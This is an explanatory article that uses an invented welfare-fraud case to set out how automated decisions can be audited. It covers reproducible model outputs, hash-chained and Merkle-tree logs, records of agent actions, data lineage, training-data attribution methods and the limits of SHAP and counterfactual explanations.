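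The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has since adopted the approach. A different graphics processor or software version can still change the output, so the record has to describe the whole set-up.

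The experiment used one harmless request and long answers. A welfare office would be more likely to ask for a short answer, such as "refer" or "pay", and most short answers would presumably be the same every time. The exceptions would be borderline cases, where the model gives the two options nearly equal probability and a claimant has particularly good reason to ask for a replay.

If exact replay is impossible, an auditor can run the case many times. If the model answers "refer" in 940 of 1,000 runs, the original answer was typical, while 60 in 1,000 would suggest that the woman was unlucky. Neither result would prove what the model wrote on 3 March, so the city should store the original output and use replay to check it.

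### Making changes to the log detectable

An organisation that expects a lawsuit has a motive to edit its records. Tamper-evident logging lets outsiders detect such edits, though it can't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

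If the city deposits the hash of the woman's record with a court on the day of the decision, it can't later change the 0.60 to 0.61 without the record failing to match the hash. The hash is a cryptographic commitment because it fixes the record's content without disclosing it. But someone can discover a single hashed field, such as household size, by hashing every plausible number and seeing which one matches. Mixing a long random number into the field before hashing prevents this.

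A hash chain avoids the clumsiness of depositing a separate hash for every record, because each record includes the hash of the one before it. Ojewale and colleagues use this method in their audit trails for language models. Their software calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous hash. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 501. The editor can correct entry 501, but that changes its hash too, so they have to correct every later entry in the log.

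A city that controls the whole log could change entry 500 and recalculate the hashes that follow, and the new chain would look valid. An auditor could detect the change only if someone outside the city government had kept a later hash from the original chain. The city should therefore send its latest hash to an independent body regularly, perhaps every night.

To check one old entry against last night's hash, an auditor would have to recalculate the chain from that entry onwards. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker:

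1. The software hashes every record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains.
4. The city deposits the root with someone independent.

With eight records, the tree has four hashes on the second level, two on the third and the root on the fourth. To prove that record 5 is in the tree, the city supplies three hashes: the hash of record 6, the joint hash of records 7 and 8, and the joint hash of records 1 to 4. The auditor hashes record 5, combines the result with these three in turn and compares the final value with the deposited root.

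Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and for about a billion records it takes 30 hashes. The auditor doesn't need to see anyone else's record, which is useful when the log contains other claimants' personal data.

Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees in its public logs of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that the trees let anyone check efficiently that a log still contains everything that was in an earlier version. Someone who has seen a signed timestamp from a log can also demand proof that the entry is there, and if the operator cannot supply it, that is evidence of a malfunction. A welfare office could similarly put a signed receipt in its letters. If a recipient's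 record later disappeared, the receipt would show that it had existed.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a research prototype that issues receipts of this kind. The software checks a request against a policy, records the result and returns a signed receipt, then groups the records into Merkle trees. The main design choice is whether the software waits until the record is saved to disk before it reports the decision. If it doesn't wait, a crash can erase the record of a decision that has already taken effect.

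In tests on one Apple computer, the prototype handled about 27,193 requests a second without waiting for records and about 242 when it waited for each one. Waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. The policy was a simple text-matching rule, so these figures measure the overhead of keeping records, not of running a model. They replace the performance claims in an earlier paper by Beshane, which the software released with that paper did not reproduce.

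None of these techniques ensures that an entry is true. If a clerk typed an extra zero in the woman's income, the tree will preserve the error. Beshane acknowledges further limits. The prototype accepts whatever the calling software reports about the model and the time, and it can't prove that the model ran at all. An operator could also leave out records before building the tree, or show one version of the log to the regulator and another to the court.

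If an operator shows outsiders different versions of the log, they can detect this by comparing the root hashes they have received. Events that were never logged are harder to find because, unlike deleted entries, they leave no gap in the sequence numbers. Finding them requires comparing the log with a second source, such as a separate list of stopped payments.

### Language models and agents

Unlike a fraud model, which receives a fixed set of inputs, an AI agent gathers its own as it works. Suppose the city replaces its model with an agent that reads the application, searches the city's policy documents, queries the tax register and recommends suspending payment. The agent might retrieve last year's income limit and apply it correctly. If the log contained only the application and the recommendation, an auditor might attribute the error to the language model rather than to the outdated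 document.

For an agent, the record therefore needs:

- the instructions that the agent received
- the text and version of each document it retrieved
- each tool call, with its parameters and result
- the order of the steps and the text passed between them
- any approval that a person gave along the way

An agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping as evidence of what it wrote, though it may not explain the action. If several agents or companies take part, they need a shared case number, because otherwise nobody can join their logs. Whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is usually best placed to assign it.

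Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, turns such needs into twelve requirements and four levels. At the first level, the organisation has general documentation and whatever logs it chose to keep. At the second, an auditor can put the steps of a decision in order, which Mahale says most monitoring software already allows. At the third, an auditor can rerun one step differently while holding everything else fixed. The fourth is meant to produce evidence that withstands a hostile challenge, for instance by keeping logs as long as the documentation they accompany.

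At the third level, the log must record, besides the conversations, the model version, the software, the processor and what each external database returned at the time. Each tool needs a label showing whether it is safe to run again, so that an auditor who replays the case does not suspend the woman's payment a second time. The software also has to derive each random number from the case, the step and the rerun number, so that an auditor can regenerate it. Mahale notes that this takes no extra effort if engineers plan for it, but is impossible to add afterwards.

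A small mathematical example shows why the random numbers are important. Mahale imagines an agent that takes four steps, two of which do not affect the outcome. The second step retrieves a fact, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth step is an action that copies the fact 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the fact and the action. In the run under investigation, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

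An auditor cannot distinguish the decisive step from one that did nothing by rerunning a step, along with all the later ones, and measuring the change in the average outcome. Rerunning the retrieval lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, but so does rerunning the irrelevant first step, because the retrieval comes after it and is rerun too.

If the auditor reuses the original random numbers for the later steps, the irrelevant step has a measured effect of zero and the retrieval still has a measured effect of 0.5. But this better test fails in about one run in ten, when the action reverses the fact. The outcome is then the average of a 0 and a 1 whatever the agent retrieved, so the retrieval's measured effect is zero even though it influenced the outcome in two opposite ways. An auditor therefore can't rule out a step's influence just because its measured effect is zero.

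The example is artificial, and Mahale had no access to a live system to test the specification on. But the example does show that a complete list of steps may not be enough to identify the one that mattered. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their audit trails, which show the order of events but not which events caused others.

Their design is better at recording the decisions that people make about a system. Software records technical events, such as a new model version or a changed instruction, and managers enter approvals and exemptions in the same log, with their reasons and any conditions. An organisation can then require an approval before each deployment and check automatically that one exists. If the city first let its agent draft recommendations and later allowed it to suspend payments by itself, the log would show who authorised the change and on what terms.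 The team has published a small working version as open-source software.

### What the records cost

For most decisions about people, storage is cheap. Solozobov estimates that a record takes 200 to 500 bytes at the lowest level of detail, 2 to 5 kilobytes at the middle level and 5 to 20 kilobytes at the highest. These sizes were not measured, but storage would still be cheap unless the estimates were far too low. A city that handles 100,000 applications a year would need at most 2 gigabytes a year for full records, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Logging is also fast. At the slower rate that Beshane measured, one computer could log a decision about each of Rotterdam's 30,000 welfare recipients in about two minutes.

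Keeping full records becomes expensive at very high volumes. A payment network that makes 1,000 fraud decisions a second would produce about 1.7 terabytes of full records a day, compared with about 43 gigabytes if each record were 500 bytes. Solozobov proposes keeping brief records of routine decisions and full records of those that are high-stakes or look unusual. This is reasonable as long as someone other than the software can judge what is unusual. A wrongly rejected payment may look routine until the customer complains, and by then the details are lost.

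Language models can also produce large records. The text of a 1,000-token answer takes up a few kilobytes, but Mahale also requires keeping the probabilities from which the software chose each token, or an adequate summary of them. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes for each probability, the full set for that answer would take up 200 megabytes. Mahale accepts that organisations will probably negotiate a weaker requirement, and that conclusions about which step mattered will then be less precise.

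Each version of the model needs to be archived only once. A simple fraud model may take a few megabytes, while one the size of Qwen3-235B takes about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A company or a large city can afford that much storage, but a deployer that rents access to a model usually has no copy to archive and depends on the provider to keep old versions.

Early deletion probably threatens audits more than the price of storage does. Mahale points out that the EU AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years but its logs for as little as six months. The ruling against Uber came six years after the drivers' complaint. By then, a provider that kept its logs for only the minimum period would still have a description of the system but no record of what it had done to the people affected.

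### Recording how a person decided

The investigator's part in the decision is the hardest to record. Under Solozobov's template, when a person overrides the system, the record must contain both outcomes, the time, the person's role or pseudonym and the reason. When the person agrees with the system, the record can state only that no override occurred. The woman's investigator agreed with the system, so the record might contain nothing about the review that cost her the money. The city can avoid this by logging the suspension as a separate human decision, because the template always requires a decision-maker and a reason for those.

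Solozobov concedes that the template records whether someone intervened but not whether the oversight was meaningful, which depends on the person having enough time, information and mental capacity. A very quick override is a partial signal, since it may indicate that nobody thought about it. It would be more useful to record how quickly people agree with the system, because those who rubber-stamp its output rarely override it.

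Collecting more data about each review has diminishing returns. A log can show that all 11 pages of the woman's file appeared on the investigator's screen, but not that the investigator read them. Tracking eye movements or keystrokes would give better evidence of reading, but it would also put staff under constant surveillance. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify such surveillance. A compulsory field for reasons is less intrusive, but busy staff may soon fill it with a stock phrase. Solozobov expects entries in the template's own fields to become similarly formulaic as record-keeping becomes routine.

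An auditor can learn more from many reviews than from one. If an investigator has upheld 500 flags out of 500 and spent a median of 40 seconds on each, the reviews were almost certainly a formality, whatever reasons the log contains. The city could slip in test files with plainly wrong scores and count how many its investigators catch. Better still, it could have investigators write down a provisional view of each file before they see the score. This would add a few minutes to each case but let an auditor see how often the score changed an investigator's mind.

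## Can a decision be traced back to its training data?

With a full record of 3 March, an auditor can confirm that version 3 of the model gave the woman a score of 0.60. But her complaint may be about the several thousand old applications the firm used to build version 3. She might ask where those applications came from and who decided which of them were fraudulent. An auditor would look for the answers in the data's lineage, which is its documented history. She might also ask which of the old applications pushed her score above the threshold, a problem researchers call data attribution.

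An organisation can answer questions about lineage if it has kept records. Attributing a decision to particular training data requires estimating how the model would have turned out with different data, and those estimates are still unreliable for large language models.

### Documenting the data

Developers commonly describe a dataset in a datasheet, which covers who collected the data, how and why. A model card does the same for a model. Ojewale and colleagues point out that both are snapshots, often compiled by hand at release. If the firm removes 300 applications a month later, the datasheet may be wrong. Version control software keeps every version of a file and records who changed it, so an auditor can retrieve the data that went into version 3. But such tools often don't record who approved a change and why.

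Ojewale and colleagues propose that the developer of a language model record the source, collection method and licence of each part of the training text, the rules for filtering it, and any exception a manager granted for a particular source. Actual records are often much worse. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documenting training data as time-consuming and optional.

The most important thing to document for a fraud model is probably the rule for labelling old cases. Suppose the firm has 2,000 old applications from each of two districts, North and South, and that 100 applicants in each district cheated. The city investigated 800 people in North but only 200 in South, choosing them at random within each district. It caught every cheat it investigated, 40 in North and 10 in South. The table shows the share of applications that would be labelled as fraud under three possible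 rules.

| Labelling rule | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| "Was investigated" | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| "Fraud found", counting everyone else as honest | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| "Fraud found", leaving out people the city never investigated | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Under either of the first two rules, a model would learn that applicants from North are four times as likely to carry the label, which is the selective labels problem again. Leaving out the district might not help, because other inputs, such as rent, could act as proxies for it. The third rule gives the true rate of 5 per cent, but only because the city chose people at random, which investigators rarely do.

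All three rules could produce a column headed "fraud". An auditor who sees only the column cannot tell which rule the city followed, so the record has to include the rule, its date and the people who applied it.

### Provenance graphs

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a common format for such histories, called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is the formal standard, and the *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains it in plain terms. PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a model. An activity is something that happened, such as labelling or training, and can use entities and produce new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. PROV also has a category for plans, the procedures agents follow, which suits labelling rules.

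In the invented case, the history of version 3 might look like this:

- A training run on 12 November (activity) produced version 3 of the model (entity).
- The training run used release 5 of the dataset (entity).
- Labelling in October (activity) produced release 5 from the investigators' old files (entity).
- A clerk (agent), acting on behalf of the city (agent), did the labelling under the city's labelling rule (plan).

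An auditor starts at version 3 and follows the links back to the labelling rule. Each revision of a dataset counts as a new entity, which should keep auditors from confusing release 5 with release 4. The links can also cross between organisations. In W3C's example, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart traces the chart back through data grouped by region to a government dataset. She also finds that a man named Derek made the chart for a company called Chart Generators Inc.

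Software can build much of this graph automatically. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a research platform where a change to the code triggers the collection of provenance data, and the resulting graph links the code, the training run and the finished version. Combining a city's records with its supplier's is harder because, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), most machine-learning tools store provenance in proprietary formats. Hashes cannot replace such a graph because, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes, cryptographic records do not capture what a file means or how it relates to the people and decisions around it.

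Even a perfect graph would show only that all of the old applications went into version 3, not how much each one mattered. *yProv4ML* (2025), which presents a tool for recording training runs in PROV format, leaves the contribution of each training example to future work.

### Estimating the influence of one old case

The most direct way to measure the influence of an old application is to train the model again without it. Call the application zᵢ. Let θ stand for the model's parameters after training on all n applications, and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training on all of them except zᵢ. Let f(θ) be the score that a model with parameters θ gives the woman. The leave-one-out effect of zᵢ on her score is then

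f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ).

Measuring this for every application takes n extra training runs. The influence function, a method from the statistics of the 1970s that researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimates the effect without retraining. It works out how the parameters would shift if zᵢ counted for very slightly less, and assumes that removing zᵢ altogether has a proportionally larger effect:

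f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits application zᵢ.
- ∇L(zᵢ, θ) is the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- ∇f(θ) is the same kind of list for the woman's score. The raised T means that one multiplies its entries by the matching entries of the list to its right and adds up the results.
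- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.
- 1/n is the weight of a single application in that average.

To illustrate the formula with a very small model, suppose the woman's score were the average label of ten similar past applicants, six labeled 1 for fraud and four labeled 0. The model's only parameter is that average, 0.60. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for a fraud case is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. The formula predicts that removing one fraud case changes her score by −0.40/10 = −0.04, to 0.56. The exact result is 5/9, or about 0.556. The city refers only scores above 0.56 to an investigator, so it would have paid her at either score, and one wrong label among the six fraud cases could have cost her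 the money.

Among thousands of applications, a single one rarely has that much influence, so the woman would do better to ask about a group, such as every case from one biased campaign. The standard method estimates a group's influence by adding up the influences of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this ignores interactions between them. If the model learns the same thing from two nearly identical files, removing both changes a great deal, even though removing only one may change almost nothing.

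### How well the estimates predict real retraining

Attribution works for simple models. When the loss is shaped like a single bowl, as in some common statistical models for scoring people, the formula is fast and close to exact. The firm may even be able to skip the formula and retrain the model without each application in turn. If training takes ten seconds, doing this for 5,000 applications takes about 14 hours on one computer.

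The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that it requires a true minimum of the loss, where the surface curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a neural network that far, and the surface is often flat or curves downwards in places. The Hessian is also too large to use directly. For a model with 4 billion parameters it has 16 billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces it with a cruder approximation.

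Researchers often test a tracing method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model on the rest, and comparing the actual changes in its output with those the method predicted. They score the method by rank correlation, where 1 means it ranked the changes perfectly and about 0 means it did no better than guessing.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best result on a language model. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They then predicted how the model would behave without a random 1 per cent of those examples, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of real retraining. Older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC calculates the influence of training examples exactly, by working backwards through every step of one specific model's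 training run. That helps someone contesting a decision made by that model, because most methods describe how an average retrained model would behave.

MAGIC also requires the developer to fix every random choice in training, such as the order of the examples, and to be able to repeat the whole run. Explaining a single output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the predictions get worse as one removes more data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this computation by handling combinations of outputs in one pass, but the language model in its tests had only 92 million parameters.

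Methods that need less computation can handle much larger models, but the evidence for them is weaker. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a small language model's training set of 1,024. Their estimates of the effects had an average correlation of about 0.40 with the measured effects. They also ran their method on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Repeated retraining was infeasible at that size, so they tested whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely. A correlation of 0.40 can help an engineer find bad data, but it is far too low to establish that a particular file caused a particular decision.

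In two experiments from late 2026, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts, so that they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact appeared in one document, a well-known attribution method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. When each fact appeared in 50, it found less than 10 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced its success to almost nothing, while an ordinary keyword search did well throughout. Welfare files resemble one another closely, so they would presumably cause similar problems. Changing how the methods treat words that the model predicts confidently, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The methods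 may therefore improve quickly.

Sindlinger and colleagues took a model's training corpus, removed the sentences that supported certain facts, such as which city is a country's capital, and trained a second model on the rest. For the facts that only the first model reproduced correctly, they checked whether attribution methods could find the removed sentences. At best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both the city and the country. In one of their models, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two. Such sentences may have contributed indirectly, but few people would accept them as the source of the fact.

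The woman also needs to know the size of an effect, because only a change of at least 0.04 would have spared her the investigation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its influence scores by training 270 small language models with different sentences removed, but cautions that the scores do not necessarily predict the size of the effect of retraining.

### Where the trail breaks

Purchased data often comes without a record of how it was produced. Verma and colleagues report poor and inaccurate labelling, especially in datasets from outside vendors. If the firm buys a list of "unreliable payers" without the seller's criteria, an auditor can use the graph to trace a decision back to the purchase, but not to the reasons people were put on the list.

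The break is more serious if the city replaces its fraud model with a general-purpose language model whose provider does not disclose the training data. The city has no lineage for most of what the model learned, and it can't use attribution because the calculations need the training examples. A few developers disclose more. Ojewale and colleagues cite OLMo, an open model whose makers document the composition of its training text in considerable detail. A city that uses a closed model can at least record its exact name and version, the licence terms and the provider's documentation.

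Several companies often shape one model. For example, one might train the general model, another fine-tune it on legal texts, and a third adapt it with a city's files and pay people to rank its answers. Each may know only its own data. Ojewale and colleagues want every handover recorded, along with where the rankings came from and which later training runs used them. Attribution usually covers only the last part of this process. MAGIC's test on Gemma and the large-scale tests of LoRIF both used fine-tuning data, so they could not show whether the original training was responsible for an output.

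Deleting a file from the training data also makes a model harder to audit. Suppose a former applicant asks the city to erase her file and the city complies. Version 3 of the model still retains whatever it learned from her file, but an auditor can no longer inspect the file or repeat the training exactly. The provenance graph can preserve the history without her personal data by recording that release 6 is release 5 minus one file, with the date and reason for the deletion.

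Deleting training data and retraining a model may not remove every fact the data supported. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a model on Wikipedia without the sentences supporting the facts it had learned, it still got 17.3 per cent of the facts in their test right, down from 20.5 per cent.

### Missing label definitions at X

Bekavac and Mayer audited X's published code and found 13 dead ends, which show how provenance can break in a large live system. They sorted components into four classes: (1) components whose behaviour an outsider can reconstruct from the code, (2) components with visible logic but unknown settings, (3) components for which only the call to an outside service is visible, and (4) components that appear only as a name. The models that rank posts belong to the third class. The code multiplies their predictions by 30 weights, all of which are zero in the release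 because X sets the real values elsewhere.

Some of the most troublesome gaps concern labels. X's language model, Grok, can attach 13 annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, low quality, or politically left or right. The published code contains filters that remove posts labelled as spam, but not the instructions to Grok or a definition of spam. An outsider can therefore trace a post's removal to the spam label but can't tell what the label means, like an auditor with an unexplained column headed "fraud". According to a comment in the code, the political label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this, but they could not check what X's unpublished services do with the label.

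Publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would not let auditors fully trace a decision, because Grok, like other language models, might give a different answer if run again. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors would also need the labels that X stored for each post.

Old code can also mislead an auditor. X's release still contains parts of its 2023 system that the 2025 system no longer uses, including 36 references to settings that the current code never defines. These look like more dead ends, and Bekavac and Mayer excluded them only because they checked which code can run. In 2023, for example, if an author paid to be "verified", X multiplied their posts' scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but verification is still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown weight. The audit covers the code that X released in September 2025,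 not the rewritten version it published in January 2026.

### What the woman could prove

Good lineage records would let the woman find out whether "fraud" in the training data meant proven fraud or only suspicion, whether the data included nationality, and whether it contained an old error about her. She could use these facts without knowing how they affected her score. If the label meant "was investigated", the city could hardly defend her score of 0.60 as a 60 per cent chance that she was cheating.

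To show that the bad label changed her result, she would need the firm to correct the labels, retrain the model and score her again. Retraining a small fraud model takes little computing time, and a new score of 0.41 would be strong evidence. A court or regulator could reasonably require this test instead of accepting an influence estimate.

If a large language model made the recommendation, nobody can yet reliably tell her which training documents led to it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples in consequential settings, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame". Likewise, if the city defended its decision by listing proven fraud cases that had supposedly guided the model, the list would be weak evidence that those cases had guided it.

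## Does an explanation show how the decision was made?

Most people in the woman's position would ask which facts about them produced the 0.60 before asking about the training data. An organisation can answer in three main ways. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough to read. It can give a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. Or it can give a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have altered the result. All three can be correct about the same decision and still give the woman different ideas of what went wrong.

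### Models that people can read

Suppose the firm had supplied a much simpler model with only two inputs:

score = 0.30 + 0.05 × (number of missing documents) + 0.20 (if the applicant recently moved)

The woman is missing two documents and recently moved, so she scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60, above the threshold of 0.56. Anyone with the formula can repeat the sum and see that nationality is not an input and that one move counts as much as four missing documents. The city needs no separate explanation because people can read the model.

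Interpretable models can also take the form of points systems, small decision trees or short lists of rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida.

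Even a readable formula doesn't show where its numbers came from. The 0.20 for moving, for example, may only reflect how the city labelled its old cases.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Nobody can read a model with thousands of parameters this way. A feature attribution instead gives each input a share of the gap between the person's score and a reference score, often the average. (The data attribution in the previous section divides responsibility among training examples, not inputs.) A widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It relies on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the share of input i is

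φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- d is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number in the group S.
- v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have this person's values and the others vary as they do in the population.
- The fraction is the probability that, if one adds the inputs in random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

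The share is therefore the average change in the score from adding the person's value for input i, taken over every possible order.

Suppose applicants have 0.4 documents missing on average and one in ten has recently moved. The average score is then 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.34. Adding the woman's missing documents before her move raises the score from 0.34 to 0.42, and adding them after raises it from 0.52 to 0.60. The increase is 0.08 either way, so that is the documents' share. The move's share is 0.18, and the two add up to the whole gap of 0.26. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for a simple sum like this one is to multiply each weight by the person's distance from the average: 0.05 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.08 and 0.20 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18.

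A letter based on these shares would give the move as the main reason. But if the city compared her only with other recent movers, whose average score is 0.52, the move's share would be zero and the documents would account for the whole gap. Each answer is right for its own comparison. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review the main methods and conclude that none is free of such assumptions, so anyone who reports an attribution should report the reference too. The shares also explain only the score, because the calculation doesn't include the threshold that decided whether she got her money.

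### The smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation does take the threshold into account. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and her colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. An organisation can provide them without disclosing its model.

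Supplying one document would have lowered the woman's score to 0.55, and the city would have paid her. Her move has more than twice the weight of her documents in the attribution, yet a single document would have been enough to change the outcome. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the most similar applicant whom the city would have paid. If she had not moved, she would have scored 0.40, which is also a valid counterfactual but doesn't help someone who has already moved. The document is the better answer for a person who wants her money, and the European Court of Justice suggested in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment that this kind of information may be enough.

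Rudin objects that the organisation rarely knows which change is easiest for the person. The missing document might be with a former landlord who no longer answers her calls. The advice can also go out of date. *ElliCE* (2026) points out that a counterfactual that works for one model can fail under another equally accurate model. Suppose the city installs a new version that adds 0.03 for each missing document and 0.24 for a move. The woman would still score 0.60, but supplying one document would only lower her score to 0.57, and she would still go to an investigator. A city that tells people what to change should arguably honour that advice when they reapply.

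### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model behaves on the case in question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss what influenced the output. Anyone can check an explanation of the two-input model against its formula. For a complex model, researchers usually change the inputs that the explanation identifies as important and measure how the score changes.

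There are several ways to test whether an explanation shows how a decision was made. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these tests can give opposite results. A test of comprehensiveness removes the inputs the explanation names and checks whether the model's score falls sharply. A test of sufficiency keeps only those inputs and checks whether the score stays high.

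Suppose a model adds 0.30 to an applicant's score for missing documents, an unexplained bank deposit, or both, and adds 0.20 for a recent move. If all three apply, removing the missing documents changes nothing, because the deposit still triggers the 0.30, while removing the move lowers the score by 0.20. Comprehensiveness therefore favours an explanation that names the move. But keeping only the documents preserves 0.30 of the increase and keeping only the move preserves 0.20, so sufficiency favours an explanation that names the documents. Because both tests can work correctly and still disagree, an auditor who reports that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" has to specify which test, and why it suits the purpose of the explanation.

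The choice can affect what people learn about their own cases. US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that selects the factors with the largest Shapley shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no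 reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. It would give neither the documents nor the deposit any credit for the 0.30, for instance. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a universal rule, but they argue that the reference should be an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan.

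*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for the words that drove six models' decisions. Two Shapley methods clearly beat the simpler technique of removing one word at a time on all three measures of faithfulness. That is a good reason to prefer the Shapley methods, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to settle one person's dispute.

### Explanations that disagree

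For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal. The team also compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses came from people who either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. An organisation facing a complaint could exploit this by trying several methods and sending the explanation that is hardest to contest.

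The same method can also give different explanations of the same decision. The Shapley formula covers every possible group of inputs, and a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's, has about 10⁹⁵ such groups. Exact shortcuts exist for some models, including those built from decision trees, but for others the software usually relies on a random sample of the groups. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues ran the same software twice on the same model and the same refused loan. The first run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. The second gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history. Such differences were common across their datasets, even for high-confidence predictions.

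An organisation can reduce the problem by using larger samples, repeating the calculation, and telling the person only about factors that consistently rank highest. It should also store the random seed and the reference data with the decision. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether a misleading explanation arose by chance or because the organisation chose a sample that suited it.

### Explanations that hide a sensitive factor

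Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate popular attribution methods so that a biased model looks fair, a practice known as fairwashing. An auditor should therefore not rely on explanations that come only from the organisation under audit.

An accurate explanation can also conceal discrimination. The woman's move may indeed have added 0.18 to her score. But if most recent movers in the city are refugees, the model is treating refugees as suspects, and she could not learn that from her letter.

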